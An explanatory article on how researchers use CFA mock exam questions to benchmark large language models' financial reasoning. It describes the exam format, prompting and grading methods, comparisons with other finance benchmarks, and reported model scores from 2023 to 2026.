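# CFA exam questions as a benchmark for financial reasoning in large language models

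## What is the CFA exam, and how is it used to test a language model?

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) Program is a series of three exams for current and aspiring investment professionals, such as analysts who value companies, managers who run portfolios of shares and bonds, and advisers to wealthy families. CFA Institute, an international association of investment professionals, runs the programme and has held exams since 1963. People who pass all three levels and meet some further conditions receive the CFA charter, which more than 200,000 people now hold. Since 2023, researchers have given practice versions of the exams to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and treated the scores as a measure of how well the models reason about finance.

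Under CFA Institute's *CFA Program policies*, people can enrol with a bachelor's degree in any subject, or as students if they take Level I no more than 23 months before graduating. People without a degree can enrol with a combined 4,000 hours of work and higher education over at least three years. The work need not be related to investment.

According to CFA Institute's *How to become a CFA® Charterholder*, the charter also requires 4,000 hours of relevant work over at least 36 months, professional references and membership of the institute. The work must involve investment decisions or produce something that informs them. At each level, candidates also complete a Practical Skills Module, a short course in a subject such as financial modelling or Python programming. According to CFA Institute's fact sheet *CFA® Charter*, candidates should expect to study for about 300 hours per level and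 take more than four years, on average, to complete the whole path, including the work experience. Researchers who test language models use only the exam papers.

The exam's subject matter comes from the investment profession. Sanders (2026), in *Navigating the CFA® Program*, describes how his department at CFA Institute uses panels, interviews and member surveys to find out what an investment job now requires, and compiles the answers into a master list, the Candidate Body of Knowledge. Material belongs on the list if it suits an early-career generalist, applies worldwide, reflects actual practice and is generally accepted. The last condition makes the exam more useful for testing a machine, because a question about generally accepted material can have one right answer. It also limits what the exam can test. Kanokogi (2026), in *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*,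 recalls that passing his three exams gave him a foundation, and that judgement came later, from markets and painful mistakes.

### The three levels

Levels I and II cover ten topic areas: ethical and professional standards, quantitative methods, economics, financial statement analysis, corporate issuers (how companies govern and finance themselves), equity investments, fixed income (bonds and other debt), derivatives, alternative investments such as private equity and real estate, and portfolio management. The 2027 curriculum, which takes effect in February 2027 according to Free Press Journal's *CFA Institute Announces 2027 Curriculum Updates*, renames corporate issuers to corporate finance and portfolio management to portfolio construction, so older and newer studies may label the same material differently.

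Level I consists of 180 standalone multiple-choice questions, each with three options, A, B and C. Candidates answer them in two 135-minute sessions, which allows about 90 seconds per question. All questions count equally and wrong answers are not penalized, so random guessing would earn about a third of the marks. In a sample question from CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level I exam*, the candidate must identify the basic assumption of technical analysis, the practice of forecasting prices from past trading. The correct option is that prices move in patterns that persist. The other two, that a share's price approaches its intrinsic value and that financial statements hold crucial information, come from a rival approach, fundamental analysis. A wrong option written to match a likely mistake is called a distractor. No question offers "all of the above" or "cannot determine" as an option.

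Level II questions come in groups of four. To answer any question in a group, the candidate needs to read its vignette, a case description that often includes tables. CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level II exam* gives the current format as 22 vignettes and 88 multiple-choice questions in two sessions of 132 minutes. That is three minutes a question, including reading time. Two of the 22 sets are being tested for future use and do not count towards the result.

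Level III also has 22 vignettes, but only 11 lead to multiple-choice questions. The other 11 lead to essay questions, which CFA Institute calls "constructed-response" questions. The answers can be much shorter than an essay. In one sample question from CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level III exam*, the candidate only has to name which of three bonds best meets an adviser's objective and give a reason. For a calculation, the correct number alone earns full marks, and a candidate who shows the working may earn partial credit. If a question calls for two reasons, the graders mark only the first two.

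According to CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Curriculum Changes Guidebook*, Level III candidates have, since 2025, chosen one of three specialised pathways (portfolio management, private wealth or private markets), which accounts for 30 to 35% of the exam. All candidates take the rest, which covers asset allocation, portfolio construction, performance measurement, derivatives and risk management, and ethics. Level III scores from a 2023 practice paper and a 2025 paper are therefore based on partly different material.

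### How people do

More than half of the candidates failed at each level in the sittings below. The May results for Level I and the results for Level II come from two CFA Institute releases (2026), the August figures for Level III from Free Press Journal's *CFA Level III Results 2026 Out At cfainstitute.org* (2026), and the long-run averages from CFA Institute's *CFA® Program candidate exam results*.

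| Level | Sitting | Candidates | Passed | First-time candidates who passed | Passed after a deferral | Average pass rate since 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | May 2026 | 31,566 | 39% | 45% | 25% | 41% |
| II | May 2026 | 18,111 | 43% | 48% | 25% | 46% |
| III | August 2026 | 13,940 | 47% | 56% | 31% | 55% |

Pass rates rise from level to level even though the exams do not get easier, because candidates must pass each level before taking the next, which makes each group more select. Preparation also matters a great deal, judging by the gap in pass rates between first-time candidates and those who had deferred the exam at least once. Because the rates cover people who registered and mostly studied, they are a poor guide to how a working fund manager would do without preparing. They also depend on the minimum passing score for each sitting, which researchers who test models have to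 estimate.

### Giving the exam to a model

Professional exams appeal to researchers because experts have already written the questions and supplied an answer key. Thousands of people take similar exams every year, so models can be compared with humans, and readers unfamiliar with AI benchmarks understand what passing means. Models had already taken medical licensing and bar exams when Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for using finance exams in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*. In their view, the earlier tests often examine recall and deduction separately, while a finance exam requires precise calculation, qualitative analysis and ethical judgement together. This is slightly unfair to the bar exam, which also includes essays, but finance exams do combine these skills. Mahfouz, Callanan and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at J.P. Morgan's AI research group, had a more commercial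 aim in *The State of the Art of Large Language Models*. They wanted to help practitioners choose models for automating financial work.

An invented question, simpler than a real Level II item, can illustrate a test run. A vignette describes a company whose shares cost $60, and a table gives its earnings per share as $4 last year and a forecast $5 next year. The candidate must find the forward price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by next year's forecast earnings per share. The options are A) 12.0, B) 13.3 and C) 15.0. The answer is A, since 60 / 5 = 12. A candidate who uses last year's earnings gets C (60 / 4), and one who averages the two years gets B (60 / 4.5).

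CFA Institute keeps its real exams secret, so researchers test models on mock exams, which CFA Institute or a commercial preparation company writes to match the real ones. Mahfouz and colleagues bought theirs from one such company, AnalystPrep, with answers, explanations, topic labels and instructions for marking the essays. Patel and colleagues used CFA Institute's own practice packs for Levels I and II and AnalystPrep exams for Level III. Their set has 980 questions from three Level I exams, two Level II exams and three Level III exams.

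Next, testers convert everything to text. They usually type out tables row by row, with a mark between the columns, so that "earnings per share" is followed by 4.00 and 5.00 on one line. They then assemble the prompt, the full text that the model receives, from an instruction, the vignette, the question and the three options. Vignettes make prompts long. In the set that Patel and colleagues used, a Level II prompt averages 1,111 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), compared with 152 at Level I. Prompts can be too long for a small model to process. OLMo 7B, an open model tested by Mahfouz and colleagues, could not fit the Level III essay cases in its input.

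The wording of the prompt also matters. A zero-shot prompt gives the model no worked examples, and a one-shot prompt gives it one. Chain-of-thought prompting, which can be combined with either, asks the model to write out its steps before it answers. Mahfouz and colleagues combined one-shot and chain-of-thought prompting. Patel and colleagues tested each model under two conditions, labeled "zero-shot" and "chain-of-thought". These labels can mislead because neither condition includes an example. The conditions differ only in whether the prompt asks for the letter straight away or for an explanation first.

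That difference matters less for a reasoning model, which its developer has trained to work through a problem at length before answering, even without being told to. Such a model can work out 60 / 5 before it replies, even when told to give only the letter. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro are two of the reasoning models that Patel and colleagues tested.

A model might answer a question with a paragraph of arithmetic that ends in "A", but the tester needs only the letter. Mahfouz and colleagues used another model, Meta's LLaMA 3 70B, to extract it. The tester then compares the letter with the answer key, and accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. A model with 83 right out of 88 scores 94.3%, and one more right answer would add 1.1 percentage points. The reasoning isn't graded at this stage, so a model that reaches the right letter through faulty reasoning gets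 the same mark as one that reasons correctly.

A language model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, because it normally chooses its words with some randomness. Testers reduce the effect on scores by setting the model's temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero where the developer allows it (GPT-5's was not adjustable), and by repeating the exam. Mahfouz and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with a different worked example each time, averaged the scores within each run and reported the median of those averages. Patel and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over their runs.

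Mahfouz and colleagues describe their test as applying the same evaluation standards that human professionals face. That is fair for the answer key and the weight of each question, but the testing conditions differ. A human candidate's result comes from one timed, supervised attempt, while a model's published score averages several attempts without a time limit.

The essay questions at Level III have no answer letter to check, so they need a grader. For the real exam, CFA Institute brings together hundreds of charterholders to mark them. Researchers mostly can't do that, so they use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's free-text answers. Patel and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini. For each answer, the judge received the case, the question, a reference answer, the model's answer and AnalystPrep's marking guide, and it awarded points up to a maximum of 132 per exam. The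 44 multiple-choice questions at Level III are worth three points each, which also totals 132, so they averaged the essay and multiple-choice percentages to get a model's overall score for the level. Mahfouz and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the essays and a human charterholder check the marking.

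## What do CFA questions ask for that simpler finance tests do not?

Many finance tests for language models isolate one skill, such as deciding whether company news is positive or negative. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, make the usual argument for CFA questions, that the exams include long cases and several tables, involve calculations as well as concepts, and cover ten subject areas. Like Patel and colleagues, they say the exams test calculation, analysis and ethical judgement together, and they say individual questions combine these skills.

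Three teams have counted what their mock exams contain, so these claims can be checked. Yao and colleagues used 1,560 multiple-choice questions from 15 of CFA Institute's own mock exams, five per level. *Can GPT Models be Financial Analysts?*, by Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues, is the earliest of the three studies and used five Level I and two Level II exams. Patel and colleagues repeated those counts on their newer questions.

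### Long cases

In the set that Yao and colleagues used, the average question runs to 146 characters at Level I, 2,148 at Level II and 2,538 at Level III. Most of the increase comes at Level II, where vignettes first appear. Callanan and colleagues measured 116 tokens at Level I and 1,058 at Level II, close to the figures from Patel and colleagues.

These figures use different units and still disagree after conversion. A token covers about four characters of ordinary English, so 1,058 tokens is around 4,200 characters, twice what Yao and colleagues report. Part of the gap probably comes from the tables, since numbers and column marks use more tokens per character than prose does. The two teams may also have counted different parts of the questions. One Level I sample question that Callanan and colleagues print has 74 characters without its three answer options and over 200 with them, which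 suggests that an average of 146 characters leaves the options out. Based on both counts, a Level II question comes with roughly 350 to 800 words of text, or one to two pages.

A Level II prompt is long for an exam question but short compared with company filings. According to *AgenticRAG* (2026), the 84 filings used in another finance test average 143 pages and 116,715 tokens. They include 10-Ks, the main annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The average filing is about 110 times as long as a Level II prompt and about five times as long as all 22 vignettes of a Level II exam together.

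Vignettes are hard more because candidates must pick out what is relevant than because they are long. In one sample that Callanan and colleagues reproduce, a wealth manager meets a new client who wants advice on alternative investments, but the question asks about a property company's adjusted funds from operations per share, a cash-based measure of its earnings. The candidate has to work out which concept is being tested. Callanan and colleagues suggest that this step, along with the extra detail surrounding the useful facts, may help explain why the models they tested did worse at Level II than at Level I.

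### Tables

Tables are also more common at Level II than at Level I. Callanan and colleagues count an average of 0.17 tables per question at Level I and 1.47 at Level II, while Patel and colleagues count 0.18 and 1.30. Most Level II vignettes outside ethics have at least one table, and the solver must first choose the right row, year and unit.

The averages for single topics are much less reliable. For quantitative methods at Level II, Callanan and colleagues found no tables, while Patel and colleagues found 1.67 per question. The newer set has only 12 questions on that topic, from three vignettes, so one case with many tables can change the average a lot. If one or two tables must fit into a prompt of about a thousand tokens along with the vignette, question and options, each can hold perhaps a dozen rows, and companies' published accounts are rarely that compact.

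### Calculation

The three teams disagree most about how many questions require a calculation. Callanan and colleagues found that 42.4% of their Level I questions did, compared with 22.0% for Patel and colleagues and 18% (162 of 900) for Yao and colleagues. The three Level II figures are close, at 45.5%, 40.9% and 39%. The table gives the Level I figures by topic, beside the exam weights from CFA Institute's *CFA Program Curriculum Changes Guidebook 2025*.

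| Topic | Weight at Level I, 2025 (%) | Weight at Level II, 2025 (%) | Level I questions with a calculation: Callanan and colleagues (%) | Patel and colleagues (%) | Yao and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and professional standards | 15–20 | 10–15 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Quantitative methods | 6–9 | 5–10 | 70.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| Economics | 6–9 | 5–10 | 50.6 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Financial statement analysis | 11–14 | 10–15 | 57.7 | 33.3 | 24.5 |
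| Corporate issuers | 6–9 | 5–10 | 59.3 | 19.5 | 8.7 |
| Equity investments | 11–14 | 10–15 | 52.5 | 28.4 | 26.1 |
| Fixed income | 11–14 | 10–15 | 43.0 | 30.8 | 31.8 |
| Derivatives | 5–8 | 5–10 | 20.7 | 20.9 | 15.7 |
| Alternative investments | 7–10 | 5–10 | 36.4 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Portfolio management | 8–12 | 10–15 | 38.3 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| All topics | | | 42.4 | 22.0 | 18.0 |

The obvious explanation for the drop is a change of syllabus. CFA Institute (2023) announced that from 2024 the programme would assume candidates knew the statistics, economics and accounting taught in introductory university courses, and moved that material into separate prerequisite readings. Patel and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to this update, which they say removed basic calculations from the exam and left more questions about applying concepts. Callanan and colleagues had used mock exams from 2023,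 before the change.

The prerequisites can't fully explain the drop in the share of calculation questions. The share fell in the three topics they affect (quantitative methods, economics and financial statement analysis), but it fell even more steeply in corporate issuers and nearly halved in equities. According to CFA Institute's *CFA Program Curriculum Changes Guidebook 2024* (2023), the institute rewrote most of the corporate issuers topic at Level I, with readings on business models, forms of ownership and governance, which lend themselves to questions in words. The changes to equities were smaller, so the drop there is more likely due to a difference in publisher. Callanan and colleagues used exams from AnalystPrep, a preparation company, while the two later Level I sets came from CFA Institute itself. A company that writes practice questions in bulk may write more calculation questions.

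Labelling accounts for some of the remaining difference. Yao and colleagues had a GPT model tag every question as either calculation or conceptual. Many questions are both, since a candidate must know which formula applies before using it, so a forced choice will label some of them conceptual. Patel and colleagues instead report the share of questions "with numerical calculation", which seems a broader category. Both teams took their Level I material from the same publisher and year. Their counts nearly match in quantitative methods, where calculation is central, but differ by about ten percentage points in corporate issuers and portfolio management, where it is often incidental. This pattern would fit a difference in how the teams classified mixed questions, although they may also have used different questions.

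At Level III, the share of questions that need arithmetic is again about 18% (40 of the 220 multiple-choice questions in the set that Yao and colleagues used). The share is highest at Level II, but even there more than half of the questions need none.

The mix of questions at Level I will probably shift again in 2027. CFA Institute (2026) has added step-by-step spreadsheet simulation to the quantitative readings and retired the quantitative prerequisite volume. In its announcement of the new curriculum, it says the changes, mainly to quantitative methods and equities, represent about 25% of the Level I exam.

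### Breadth, and ethics beside arithmetic

Of the claims made for CFA questions, breadth is the best supported. No topic makes up more than 20% of Level I or 15% of Level II, so a model that could answer only bond questions or only accounting questions would fail badly. At Level III, outside the specialised pathways, asset allocation and portfolio construction each make up 15 to 20%, derivatives and risk management together make up 10 to 15%, ethics makes up 10 to 15%, and performance measurement makes up 5 to 10%.

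Ethics has been the most heavily weighted topic at Level I. That ends in 2027, when ethics drops to 10–15% and quantitative methods rises to 11–14%, according to CFA Institute. *CFA Curriculum Changes 2027*, from the preparation site 300Hours, reports that the Level I weights had not changed since 2024. A model's total Level I score in 2027 will therefore depend a little more on mathematics and a little less on rules of conduct.

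The CFA exam tests both calculation and ethical judgement, but rarely in the same question, contrary to what Yao and colleagues suggest. By their own tags, only one of the 237 ethics questions in their set involves a calculation. Patel and colleagues found no ethics questions with calculations at Level I or Level II.

An ethics case from the set used by Patel and colleagues shows what CFA questions can leave out. An analyst at a brokerage receives a forecast, based partly on out-of-date data, that an airline will probably go bankrupt within a year. He wants to publish quickly, does limited research of his own, decides that the airline will survive, and considers a "Buy" report. At work, the hard part would be judging how far the old data undermine the forecast and whether his own research is good enough to publish on, which takes both numerical and ethical judgment. But the question that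 Patel and colleagues print is whether he and his supervisor broke the rules by selling a portfolio model they had built for their own use. Answering it requires the rule on outside work and the order of events, but no numbers.

CFA ethics questions test the rules in CFA Institute's own code, which changes over time. In 2023 the institute's governors added a standard on professional competence and revised the one on conflicts of interest. The revised standard requires members to avoid or disclose conflicts, while the earlier wording did not mention avoiding them. A high ethics score therefore partly reflects a model's knowledge of the current edition of this one professional code.

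### A worked item

The following question is invented, but it follows the Level II format and covers free cash flow valuation, which has its own reading in the Level II syllabus.

An analyst is valuing Corran Tools, a maker of workshop equipment whose growth has stabilized. She expects cash available to shareholders to grow 4% a year indefinitely and requires a return of 10%. The company has 50 million shares. The case includes these figures for the latest year.

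| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net income | 120 |
| Depreciation | 40 |
| Capital spending | 70 |
| Increase in working capital | 15 |
| Net borrowing | 20 |
| Dividends paid | 45 |

Using free cash flow to equity, the value of one share is closest to: A) $26.00, B) $31.67 or C) $32.93.

Free cash flow to equity is the cash that a company could pay its shareholders after covering its costs, its investment and its dealings with lenders. Net income is the starting point. Depreciation reduces profit, but no cash leaves the company, so the analyst adds it back. Capital spending (on machines and buildings) and extra working capital (stock and unpaid customer bills, for instance) use cash that the profit figure has not deducted, so she subtracts both. New borrowing, net of repayments, brings cash in:

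120 + 40 − 70 − 15 + 20 = 95

The dividends play no part, because the measure is what the company could pay and not what it did pay.

A share is worth the sum of all future cash flows, each discounted at the required return r. If the latest cash flow is F and it grows at a rate g for ever, the sum is

F(1 + g)/(1 + r) + F(1 + g)²/(1 + r)² + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r), so the terms form a geometric series. When g is smaller than r, the series has a finite total, F(1 + g)/(r − g). The numerator is next year's cash flow, because a buyer today does not receive last year's. Here it is 95 × 1.04 = 98.8. Dividing by 0.10 − 0.04 gives $1,646.7 million, and dividing that by 50 million shares gives $32.93, option C.

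Both wrong options come from specific mistakes. A candidate who forgets the first year's growth computes 95 / 0.06 / 50 and gets $31.67. One who leaves out the borrowing starts from 75 instead of 95 and gets $26.00. The options therefore test whether the candidate knows what belongs in the cash flow and when the first payment arrives. The question also tests whether the candidate can ignore the dividends, which look relevant.

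The answer options also help the solver catch mistakes, a check that an analyst with a spreadsheet doesn't have. Someone who adds the working capital instead of subtracting it gets $43.33, sees that this isn't an option, and goes back to look for the error.

The case also supplies everything an analyst would find difficult. It gives the growth rate, the required return and the method, and it implies that the latest year was normal. These matter far more than the arithmetic. With growth of 3% instead of 4%, the same formula gives $27.96 a share, and with 5% it gives $39.90. A one-point change in the growth rate in one direction therefore moves the answer by more than forgetting the first year's growth does, and a one-point change in the other moves it by nearly as much as leaving out the borrowing. Exam writers can hardly avoid supplying these assumptions, since they need questions with one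 right answer.

### Single-skill tests and questions about filings

*FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024), which gathers 36 datasets covering 24 tasks, shows the contrast with older finance tests most clearly. In sentiment labelling, a model reads a short financial text and answers positive, negative or neutral. In related tasks, it labels sentences on monetary policy as hawkish (leaning towards higher interest rates) or dovish (leaning towards lower ones), or picks out the names of companies and people. None of these tasks needs a formula or a table. The 15 models tested, including GPT-4, already did well at extracting information and classifying text, but poorly at forecasting and writing summaries.

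FinBen covers less financial theory than the CFA exams but more kinds of task. These include scoring borrowers from customer records, predicting whether a share price will rise or fall, and trading ten stocks over a simulated year.

Question answering over company reports comes closer to the CFA format. *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains questions written by eleven finance professionals, each about one page of a large American company's earnings report. One question asks how the number of shares that vested, or became the employees' own, changed between 2005 and 2006. The page gives the total value vested in each year and, in a table, the average value per option, so the solver divides twice and subtracts once: 9,413 / 20.01 − 8,249 / 9.48, a fall of about 400 in the report's units. A single operation is enough for 59% of the questions, and only 8% need three or more, while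 the CFA item worked earlier takes eight. FinQA also excludes pages with more than one table and tables with more than 20 rows.

Two professionals hired as a check answered 91% of a sample correctly, while untrained online workers answered 51% correctly. The best system of 2021 reached 65%. The professionals presumably did better than the online workers because they knew the financial vocabulary, since the arithmetic is simple enough for anyone.

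In *FinanceBench* (2023), Islam, Kannappan and colleagues argue that existing tests, including the CFA study by Callanan and colleagues, are too far removed from analysts' daily work. That work, they argue, is largely finding information in documents and reasoning about it, so a test should not simply supply the evidence. A typical FinanceBench question asks for Boeing's cost of goods sold in 2022. The accounting is trivial, but the solver has to find the figure in a filing that can run to 250 pages. When GPT-4 Turbo had to search a shared store of all the filings, it answered wrongly or declined to answer 81% of the time. That result reflects the models and search tools of 2023.

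The objection to the CFA exams is fair, since a vignette supplies the facts, much like the oracle setting that Islam and colleagues included only for reference, in which the model receives the page that holds the answer. But CFA questions also require the candidate to work out which method to use, and FinanceBench questions mostly do not. Of the FinanceBench questions that Islam and colleagues classified, 28% need only extraction, 66% need numerical reasoning, mostly ratios of reported figures, and 6% need logical judgement about the company. Someone who had never heard of free cash flow valuation could answer many of them by searching the filing and doing simple arithmetic.

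Researchers still use FinanceBench. *Bad Genius* (2026) ran it with GPT-5.4, which first had to find the right company and period among 366 similar filings. Newer benchmarks make both the search and the reasoning harder. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,472 SEC filings from 43 companies. A third of its questions use one passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years.

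| Question set | Questions | What the answer draws on | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrase Bank, as used by Xie and colleagues | 970 | A short financial text | One of three labels |
| FinQA, from Chen and colleagues | 8,281 | One report page, 688 tokens on average | A number, in at most five steps |
| CFA Level II mock exams, from Callanan and colleagues | 176 | A case, with a prompt of 1,058 tokens on average | One of three letters |
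| FinanceBench, from Islam and colleagues | 10,231 | Filings of up to 250 pages | A figure or a short judgement |
| Fin-RATE, from Jiang and colleagues | 7,500 | One to about six passages, 2,649 words each on average | A figure, comparison or account of a trend |

Jiang and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5. Accuracy was 14.35% lower on questions comparing companies than on questions about a single passage, and 18.60% lower on questions tracking a company over time. These results warrant some caution because a language model drafted the questions and people checked them afterwards, whereas finance professionals wrote FinQA's. Still, a two-page vignette contains little that resembles either kind of comparison.

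Another question set, *Show Your Work* (2026), tests whether a model can show where its number came from. The model sees three pages of a recent filing in random order (the one with the answer, its neighbour and one chosen at random) and must support every answer with a word-for-word quotation. A program then grades the figure against the filing's machine-readable tags.

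## How have models scored since 2023?

In 2023 the best model answered about three quarters of Level I questions and about three fifths of Level II questions correctly. By December 2025 the best scores were 97.6% at Level I and 94.3% at Level II, and models had begun to do well at Level III too, including its essays. Researchers measured these scores with different mock exams, prompts and graders. The improvement is too large for those differences to explain, but its size at Level III depends heavily on which figures one compares.

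### From ChatGPT to GPT-4o

Callanan and colleagues published the first results in 2023. They gave their seven mock exams to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they call ChatGPT. They left out Level III because experts would have had to mark the written answers, which is expensive. They tested each model with prompts that contained only the question, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts that included two to ten sample questions with answers.

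ChatGPT scored 58–63% at Level I and 46–48% at Level II, while GPT-4 scored 73–75% at Level I and 57–62% at Level II. Guessing alone would earn 33%, so the Level II scores overstate how many questions the models could answer without guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/3. A score of 47% implies that k is only about 0.2, and GPT-4's best Level II score, 61.9%, implies that k is 0.43. These are rough estimates, since models can often rule out one option on questions they can't answer, but they suggest that ChatGPT had mastered little of Level II.

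Mahfouz and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, then widened the test to 14 models and all three levels. Their Level I and II exams were probably much the same as those in the earlier study, since both teams used five Level I and two Level II exams that AnalystPrep wrote for 2023, and the weights of the ten topics match to within about a percentage point. The two studies are therefore unusually easy to compare. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, scored 88.1% at Level I and 76.7% at Level II, about 14 or 15 points above GPT-4's best scores in the earlier study.

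Part of that gain could come from the prompt, which in the second study included a worked example and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was tested in both studies, scored one to seven points higher in the second, depending on the exam level and on which of the earlier prompts is used for comparison. Most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o therefore probably comes from the models rather than the prompt.

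On Level III, no model reached the team's estimate of a passing score. GPT-4o got 63.4% of the multiple-choice questions right but earned only 46.2% of the essay marks, for 55.0% overall. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat GPT-4o on Level II and on the Level III multiple-choice questions, but earned only 6.8% of the essay marks.

Nine of the 14 models were open, meaning anyone could download and run them. The best of these, Mixtral-8x22B from the French company Mistral, scored 69.1% at Level I and 61.4% at Level II, so open models were roughly a year behind OpenAI's. The lowest scorer, Google's Gemma 2B, got 38.9% and 35.2%, barely better than guessing.

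### The jump with reasoning models

Three teams measured another jump in scores in 2025. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025) tested only Level III, which no model had passed. They used 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions from AnalystPrep, with the essays worth 149 points in total. They ran 23 models, from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini. o4-mini came first with 79.1% overall, the average of 75.0% on multiple choice and 83.2% on the essays. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash followed with 77.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 75.9%.

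These overall scores are slightly inflated because the team tried several prompting methods on each model and reported the best result for each half of the exam. The two best results for o4-mini came from different methods, so its 79.1% combines two separate runs. The effect is probably small, since using one method throughout lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 75.9% to 75.1%.

The leading models scored similarly on the multiple-choice half, where the best got 46 of the 60 questions right and most of the others got between 43 and 45. Their essay scores ranged from 63% to 83%. On average, reasoning models beat the others by less than four points on multiple choice (73.1% to 69.4%) and by about twelve on the essays (73.7% to 61.9%). They also took about three times as long to answer.

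Yao and colleagues found a much larger effect of reasoning on multiple-choice questions. They compared three OpenAI models on their 1,560 questions: GPT-4o, the reasoning model o1, and o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model. The prompt contained no worked example and asked for a letter and an explanation of at most 100 words. Without reference texts, o1 scored 94.8% at Level I, 89.3% at Level II and 79.1% on the multiple-choice part of Level III. GPT-4o scored 78.6%, 59.5% and 64.1%, and o3-mini scored between the two at every level.

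At Level II, o1 scored 30 points higher than a model the same company had released earlier that year. Both models answered the same questions under the same prompt, so the exam can't explain the gap. A likely reason is that o1 is a reasoning model and Level II questions take several steps. The test had no essay questions, so it didn't measure how o1 would have done on the essay half of Level III.

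In December 2025 Patel and colleagues tested six reasoning models on 980 questions from all three levels. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro got 97.6% at Level I, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 94.3% at Level II. (The paper's abstract gives the 97.6% as a Level II score, but the results table and conclusion put it at Level I.) At Level III, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best multiple-choice score, 86.4%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro had the best essay score, 92.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest scores of the six at Levels I and II, about 91% and 85%.

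No model was best at every level. GPT-5 led at Level II but ranked near the bottom of the six models at Level III, scoring at most 75.0% on multiple choice and 71.8% on the essays. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored higher than its predecessor on the essays but lower on the Level III multiple-choice questions (80–82% against 84–86%). There are only 132 of these questions, so the drop is three to eight questions, depending on the prompts compared.

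### Scores from 2026

*FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest test so far. It ran 17 models on 10,198 multiple-choice questions from preparation materials. Of these, 7,631 are CFA questions and the rest are for the Financial Risk Manager exams, a separate certification.

In the paper's main results table, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored only 71.7% at CFA Level II, more than 20 points below the best score from 2025. The score is low because 2,573 of the questions had lost something the solver needs, such as the vignette or a table, when someone split a case into separate questions. On the questions with their full context, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.1% at Level I, 93.9% at Level II and 90.5% at Level III. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.8%, 93.9% and 89.6%. Only these full-context figures are comparable with the earlier studies, whose questions came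 with their cases.

Two smaller tests from 2026 produced lower scores. *FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,680 questions in the style of the three CFA levels, collected from public websites and teaching materials. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.8%, 91.8% and 82.4% on the three levels, in order. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when a question lacks a necessary fact. Its baseline uses complete questions chosen to be difficult, and GPT-5.2 scored 83.8% on the 604 in English.

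A few of the 2026 scores look wrong as measures of ability. Stanishevskii and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 73.2% at Level I and 69.6% at Level II, while the older GPT-5.2 scored 87.4% and 88.7%. These two models scored about the same on three established tests of questions about company reports. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored below DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, at all three CFA levels. Something in the set-up, such as a limit on how long the models could reason or trouble with the answer format, is a more likely cause than weaker knowledge of finance. Neither team explains the low scores.

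All of these 2026 scores come from researchers outside the companies that developed the models. None of the three teams scored essay answers, and Lin and colleagues set aside 147 Level III essay questions. Gemini 3.0 Pro's 92.0%, from December 2025, therefore remains the highest essay score in these studies, and no newer model has an essay score.

### Why the scores do not form one series

The table gives the main scores as the percentage of questions answered correctly or, for essays, the percentage of marks earned. A range covers the different prompts a team tried. The scores from Shetty and colleagues are o4-mini's best results, and those from Lin and colleagues cover only questions with their full context. ChatGPT means GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout.

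| Study | Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callanan and colleagues | ChatGPT | 58.0–63.0 | 45.7–47.6 | – | – |
| Callanan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 73.2–74.6 | 57.4–61.9 | – | – |
| Mahfouz and colleagues | ChatGPT | 63.8 | 52.3 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| Mahfouz and colleagues | GPT-4o | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.4 | 46.2 |
| Shetty and colleagues | o4-mini | – | – | 75.0 | 83.2 |
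| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 78.6 | 59.5 | 64.1 | – |
| Yao and colleagues | o1 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 79.1 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | ChatGPT | 58.9–64.4 | 43.8–48.3 | 52.3–54.5 | 44.4 |
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-4 | 73.3–80.9 | 55.7–69.9 | 59.8–65.9 | 57.8–58.1 |
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-4o | 80.0–90.6 | 71.6–73.9 | 63.6–68.9 | 62.8–66.7 |
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-5 | 96.1–96.7 | 92.6–94.3 | 73.5–75.0 | 71.8 |
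| Patel and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.7–96.1 | 92.6 | 84.1–86.4 | 78.2–82.8 |
| Patel and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0–97.6 | 92.0–93.2 | 80.3–81.8 | 86.6–92.0 |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 82.7 | 73.7 | 71.6 | – |
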